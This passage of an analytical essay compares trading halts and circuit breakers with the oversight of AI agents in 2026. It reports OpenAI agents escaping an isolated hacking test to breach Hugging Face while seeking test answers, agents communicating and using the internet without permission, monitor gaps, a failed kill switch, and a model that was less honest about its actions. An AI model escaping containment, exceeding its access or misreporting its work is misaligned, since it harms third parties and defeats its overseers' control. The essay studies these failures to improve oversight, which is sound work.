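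This does not explain everything, because a large ETF that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares was also extremely volatile, although delays on the New York exchange did not affect its holdings directly. Not everyone regarded the halts as a failure. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) says they were intended to prevent contagion across the market, and that inconsistencies in when and how the exchanges responded made matters worse. In a survey of ETF providers, traders and exchange officials soon after the event, most wanted to change the rules on halts but could not agree how. The exchanges agreed to harmonize their procedures the following year.

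### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

Traders may also hurry to sell before a halt prevents them from doing so. Their selling would push the price towards the trigger, so the safeguard would help cause the event it responds to. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The evidence on how prices behave near daily limits is mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one. *Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling?* found that prices on the Shanghai exchange moved faster and trading became more intense near the limits, although volume was lower than normal near the lower limit.

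Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found the opposite in 3,271 short interruptions on two large European trading venues. Trading became less aggressive and prices less volatile as the trigger approached.

Studies also disagree about March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 set off market-wide halts in several countries. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examined nine of these halts in six countries. Price movements accelerated before the limit was reached, but trading volume fell in most cases, which does not fit a simple rush to sell. The World Federation of Exchanges studied the four market-wide halts in the United States and found no sign of a magnet effect, as Global Trading reports. It also found that market conditions generally improved afterwards, though it is the exchanges' trade association and has an interest in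 the findings.

The length of the interruption may explain some of the disagreement. A daily price limit can prevent a trader from selling until the next day, while most of the European interruptions lasted only minutes, so traders had less reason to rush to sell before one began. China's experience in January 2016 fits this explanation. New rules there paused trading for 15 minutes after the main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after it fell 7 per cent. On two days in one week, the index reached the 7 per cent limit within minutes of the end of the pause, and the regulator then suspended the rules.

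It is hard to tell from any of these studies what would have happened without a limit. A price that reaches its limit was probably already moving unusually fast, so the limit may not have caused the acceleration just before it. Halts come during extreme turmoil, which often subsides by itself, so calmer trading afterwards does not prove that the halt helped. The evidence shows that a rush is not inevitable, but it does not show that halts reliably calm markets.

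### A fast loop to stop and a slow loop to decide

Most of these remedies use an automatic loop to stop the process quickly, and people then decide more slowly what to change. The automatic loop only has to detect that something is wrong. Once the process has stopped, people can take as long as they need to find out what is wrong without the damage growing. Ashby's ultrastable system also combined two loops, but its second loop tried new settings while the first was still running, so damage could grow during the search.

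This works only if stopping is safe. A broker that disconnects its router loses business and still has to deal with the positions it has built up, but those positions stop growing. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so its automatic systems must hand over to something that can keep it flying.

A stop that is safe for one firm may also be dangerous for others. The CFTC and SEC found that during the flash crash, many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. This was sensible for each firm, but many of these firms normally provided the offers to buy, and when they stopped together, some shares had almost no buyers left. The exchange's five-second pause avoided this problem in the E-mini because it stopped buyers and sellers alike and the auction gathered orders before trading resumed.

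The automatic loop must also monitor a variable that changes early and reflects the harm. The mutual fund's program responded to volume and so sold faster into a falling market. Knight's price limit could not detect a flood of ordinary orders. Price bands would probably have missed much of Knight's error, since by the SEC's count only 37 of the 154 stocks moved in price by more than 10 per cent while Knight did most of the trading. A count of orders sent for each customer order would have revealed the fault almost immediately, because the router was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order.

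The slow loop can fail as well. On a Monday morning in October 2011, Knight accidentally traded on test data from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted the hours of the system involved, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders and what would stop them. Knight could have learned more from this small error, ten months before the large one, but used it only to prevent a repeat.

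## Overseeing AI agents before and after they act

In the summer of 2026, while testing AI agents, OpenAI fixed a small error but missed what it implied, as Knight Capital had. An *AI agent* is a program built on a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task in many steps. Many agents can run at once, day and night, and they can work faster than anyone can read what they are doing. Their overseers therefore face Wiener's problem of learning too late what a machine has done.

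*On Controllability of AI* cites the cybernetic proof in its argument about AI. Developers mostly describe their oversight in computer security terms, so classing it as regulation by error or by cause is an interpretation. The dates of recent incidents are a good test of that interpretation.

### Noticing and telling

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

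The table lists this breach alongside two other incidents from 2026. One involved OpenAI's agents and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The other involved evaluations that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had misconfigured.

| Incident | Action began | Developer noticed | Others learned from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
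| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australian government on 10 September |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July |

OpenAI took nine days to realize that its agents were inside Hugging Face, and told the company the same day. With the Medicare portal, noticing took six to eleven weeks, and telling the government took another 10 to 40 days. Anthropic disclosed its incidents at least 13 weeks after the first one, but these dates do not show how much of that time passed before Anthropic knew.

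Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and said it had used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

In all three cases the developer found out after its agents had acted, so its oversight of these harms was error-controlled. There were other cases too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since searched the records of its models' past activity and has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. Any action found only through this search had gone unnoticed since it happened.

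### Three warnings before the breach

OpenAI did have earlier information. Its staff noticed something wrong on at least three occasions before 11 July.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with others, and agents using the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
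| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and tightened its settings, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff stopped the tests and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

The first three signals were precursors of the breach and came about six weeks, two weeks and six days before it, which left plenty of time to act. But OpenAI did not understand what the signals meant, just as Knight's staff did not understand what they were seeing when they watched the positions pile up. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp at the time that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

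The decision of 27 June is easier to understand than hindsight suggests. A test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that resembles an attack, so an alarm for such activity is weak evidence that the agents have chosen the wrong target. The repairs of early July are more troubling because, although they closed the routes the agents had used, agents found another the day after testing resumed. OpenAI later concluded that training had reinforced the habit of using improvised channels to collaborate, so by then the cause was partly in the model and could not be fully fixed by repairing the test environment.

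Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings is therefore OpenAI's own. It is believable because it embarrasses the company, but it may be incomplete.

### A faster response to errors

OpenAI's main response was to shorten the delay. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine the agents' reasoning and actions and pass anything worrying to more powerful monitors. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

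The rule about pausing matters more than the exact number of minutes. Staff now need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule separates the fast decision to stop from the slower investigation, as the better safeguards in share trading do.

An hour is short compared with the three days between the agents reaching the internet and the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI claims that its new monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But an hour would have been too long at Knight, where the whole loss took 45 minutes. The hour also starts only when the monitors detect something, so the target doesn't limit how long a problem can go undetected.

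OpenAI's claim about the monitors is plausible but generous, because the people who assessed them already knew what to look for. In a pilot review they published in October, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

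OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models being watched, though the figure varies widely between tasks. An alert is useful only if staff can then stop the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. OpenAI says it is building tools to halt whole classes of tests at once, and to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

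### Deadlines for reporting

Several laws limit how long an AI developer may take to report an incident to the authorities. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. Other such laws include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

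| Rule | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
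| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |

California's definition of an incident mostly covers events that injure or kill someone, or that make a catastrophe materially more likely, so it is doubtful that the Hugging Face breach would have qualified. Models that a developer never releases are another difficulty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers released models but only some of the risks from models used internally. The model that did most of the hacking in July was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

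Where a reporting deadline applies, it can speed up disclosure. If a 72-hour limit had covered the Medicare incident, the Australian government would have heard about it 7 to 37 days sooner. Earlier notice could help because an organization that knows of an intrusion can change its passwords, find out what else the agents accessed and warn others who use the same software. Regulators who receive reports from several developers may also notice a pattern that no single developer can see.

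But the deadline in each of these rules starts only when the developer knows of an incident. Even with the 72-hour limit, the government would have waited 47 to 77 days after the event. A deadline would have made no difference to Hugging Face, since OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection. A deadline that runs from discovery may even reward developers for not looking hard. Lawmakers could count from the event instead, but that would punish developers for harms nobody could have found sooner. Requiring developers to monitor their agents would probably be better. A reporting deadline can't undo the first harm, so it is useful for limiting the spread of the damage and preventing the next case.

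### Asking before acting

A person who must approve an agent's important actions learns of each one before it has any effect. The proposed action is the precursor, so for the outside world this is regulation by cause, provided that the person can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

OpenAI uses a version of this for models that work on long tasks. A monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The result is encouraging, but the designers knew these cases in advance, and a replay cannot measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work over months of ordinary use.

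A person has limited capacity to approve actions, like Ashby's general with his ten signallers. Suppose an agent acts once every five seconds and has to ask about one action in 100, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each request. In an eight-hour day the reviewer can answer 960 requests and each agent makes about 58, so one person can oversee 16 agents. If the agents had to ask about one action in ten, the same person could not keep up with two. Reviewers under this pressure are likely to approve requests without reading them.

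A second model can review actions as fast as the first takes them. OpenAI offers its customers such a reviewer, which either blocks a risky action or asks the user about it. In preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested. Automated review removes the bottleneck, but the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it reviews. It can also miss harm that builds up from many ordinary steps, as Knight's limit on single orders did.

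Competition discourages companies from requiring human approval before their AI agents act. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, predicts that developers will remove people from the process once they no longer improve the result, whatever the developers now intend. Waiting for approval makes a company slower than competitors that don't require it, and its customers see only the delay unless something goes wrong.

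### Limiting what an agent can reach

A limit on an agent's access, like the tortoise's shell, blocks many different disturbances without having to sense their causes or identify them. An agent with no route to the internet cannot attack another company, whatever its reasons for trying. Such a limit raises no false alarms and needs no time to respond, but it always blocks useful actions along with harmful ones.

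Developers relied on isolation in July, and it failed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes from this failure that it should not depend on isolation alone. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, inside several layers of protection, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI says in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that these tests cover escapes from isolated machines, paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should be separate.

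The agents succeeded at all three, at least in part. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. OpenAI adds that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This modest claim covers only the routes that OpenAI's own agents looked for.

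Multiple layers of control help most when they fail for different reasons. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in 1,000 if the failures were independent. If all three depended on one shared service, a fault in that service could disable them all at once. An agent that keeps trying is well suited to finding such a fault. This is why OpenAI now asks for overlapping controls that do not depend on one another, and monitoring to show when one has failed.

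### Tests before release

Developers test a model before release to look for tendencies that could cause problems later. A recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in the autumn of 2026 but cancelled. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

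Here the regulator acted before the model reached the public. OpenAI lost a product it had spent months on, while its rivals kept releasing theirs. Nobody can now observe what the model would have done with millions of users, so it will remain uncertain whether the alarm was justified.

Some faults are too rare for tests to find. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer warns of problems that evaluators would miss but that would occur once many people used the system. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of missing this, but a million tasks in ordinary use would produce it about ten times. Tests also become less useful if models recognize them and behave differently.

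Testing a model for dangerous skills can cause harm before the model is released. The Hugging Face breach happened during such a test, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that it could measure the models' capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, already addressed harm before release in 2025. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches "Critical", the highest level of dangerous capability, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. But the rule takes effect only once OpenAI decides that a model may have reached that level, and OpenAI did not decide this about Astra until 7 August, weeks after the breach.

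### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This reverses the burden of proof. Work stops unless somebody has made the argument, so nobody has to wait for an error before stopping it.

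On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for applying the idea to *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any such run of a leading model continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only training, not a model's use inside or outside the company.

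*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes some good features of the procedure. A colleague from another team writes a report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

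A safety case can address only the causes its writers have thought of. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* also warns of motivated reasoning, since people whose job is to argue for safety may stop looking for evidence against it. The dissenting report is a sensible answer, but its author and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants the model. Each review takes time, and a cautious reviewer will sometimes hold up a run that would have been harmless. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in late September, and no record yet shows how many bad runs such reviews prevent.

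### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training twice in the second half of 2026. Both pauses were largely corrections that followed errors.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, and by 25 July it had halted all work on the model mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Its reasons were the breach and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. The second reason was a warning about a harm that had not yet occurred, so the pause was partly regulation by cause. That month, Anthropic held instead that developers who followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report would not need to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI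 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet despite August's stronger controls. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, fixed the flaws its test agents found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the access to 2 September, 18 days before the pause, but that may be a typo for 20 September.

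These pauses resemble the homeostat's search for settings that work. The August settings lasted about a month. OpenAI's engineers search much more intelligently than the homeostat's rotating switch, and they now test new settings by attacking them, but they still started searching in response to real errors.

By the end of November, developers were discussing rules that would be triggered by capability itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, to require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed threshold. Such a threshold works as a precursor and needs a reliable measure to be useful. OpenAI favours one based on how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief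 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and leave out the gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new leading models by six weeks and said it made this decision independently of any security incident. If that is true, it is a rare example of a developer slowing down without an error to prompt it.

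Governments have also considered powers to stop AI systems in an emergency. The trade blog Bureau of AI, in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, counted three such proposals in California and Congress in November, none of them yet law. It makes the fair point that a power to shut a system down is little use until officials have settled what evidence should trigger it and someone has tested the procedure.

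### Learning from release

OpenAI has long defended *iterative deployment*, which means releasing models in steps, watching how people use them and correcting what goes wrong. Clymer's point about rare faults is one of the best arguments for it. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, no affordable test will reliably find it, but a limited release might, while few people are exposed. Users also do things that testers never think of. A developer that released no model until it had proved it safe would learn little about real use and might then release a much more powerful system all at once.

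David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026 because he had lost faith in fixing problems as they appear. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that this approach is bound to fail once agents act on their own, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI laboratories to have the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, where no single mistake leads to disaster, because an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a meltdown.

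His comparison also slightly supports his opponents, because aviation and nuclear power became careful partly by learning from accidents that killed people. The dispute between Wildavsky and Bostrom applies to whether AI developers can do the same. The answer depends on whether the early errors of AI agents will be both survivable and similar enough to the later ones for developers to learn from them.

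The Hugging Face breach is evidence for both sides. It did limited damage, and OpenAI changed its monitoring, isolation and rules for stopping as a result, which is how learning in steps should work. But OpenAI had not learned in time from the smaller errors of May and June. Releasing in steps is reasonable for faults that appear early and do limited harm, if the developer waits long enough between steps to find them. It offers little protection against an agent that behaves well until it has enough access to do something irreversible.

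### Harm without an incident

All these forms of oversight assume that somebody would recognize a bad outcome. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way in which people could lose control of their future without any identifiable failure. They argue from how institutions depend on people:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences.
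2. AI systems could come to replace people in most of these roles, because they would do the work better or more cheaply.
3. Institutions that no longer needed people would have less reason to serve them, and people would have less power to insist.
4. Losses in one area would make losses in others harder to resist, as when companies that need few workers use their wealth to influence the law.

Each replacement might look like an improvement to the person who chose it. No agent would have to break a rule, so monitors would have nothing to flag and developers would have nothing to report, just as the girl who leaned against the stove had no pain to warn her.

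Kulveit and colleagues do not base their argument on Ashby, but his scheme shows what is unusual about it. The error can grow while the disturbance stays the same, because the regulator itself weakens. People both show that something is wrong and correct it through wages, votes and strikes. If their influence acted like the gain of a proportional loop and fell from 99 to 9, a steady disturbance of 100 would leave an error of 10 instead of 1. At a gain of 1, the error would be 50.

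Critics doubt the third step. They argue that if AI systems do what people ask, people can ask them to warn of a loss of influence and help prevent it. Owners would still have their property and citizens their votes, even if nobody needed their labour. Earlier waves of automation also displaced many workers without leaving people in general powerless. Defenders answer that those workers could move to jobs that machines could not do, and that a warning is of little use to people who would lose too much by acting on it alone. thezvi agrees with the defenders and expects competition to push people into handing over authority even if developers solve every technical problem of making AI obedient.

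Kulveit and colleagues' argument is coherent, but they infer the outcome from incentives and have not observed it. Its likelihood depends on how completely AI replaces human work and on whether laws protect people who have little economic power, and nobody can measure either yet. They recommend tracking human influence in the economy, culture and politics, which amounts to building a sensor for a variable that has none. The sensor's designers would have to decide how much influence people ought to keep while people still had enough to enforce that decision.
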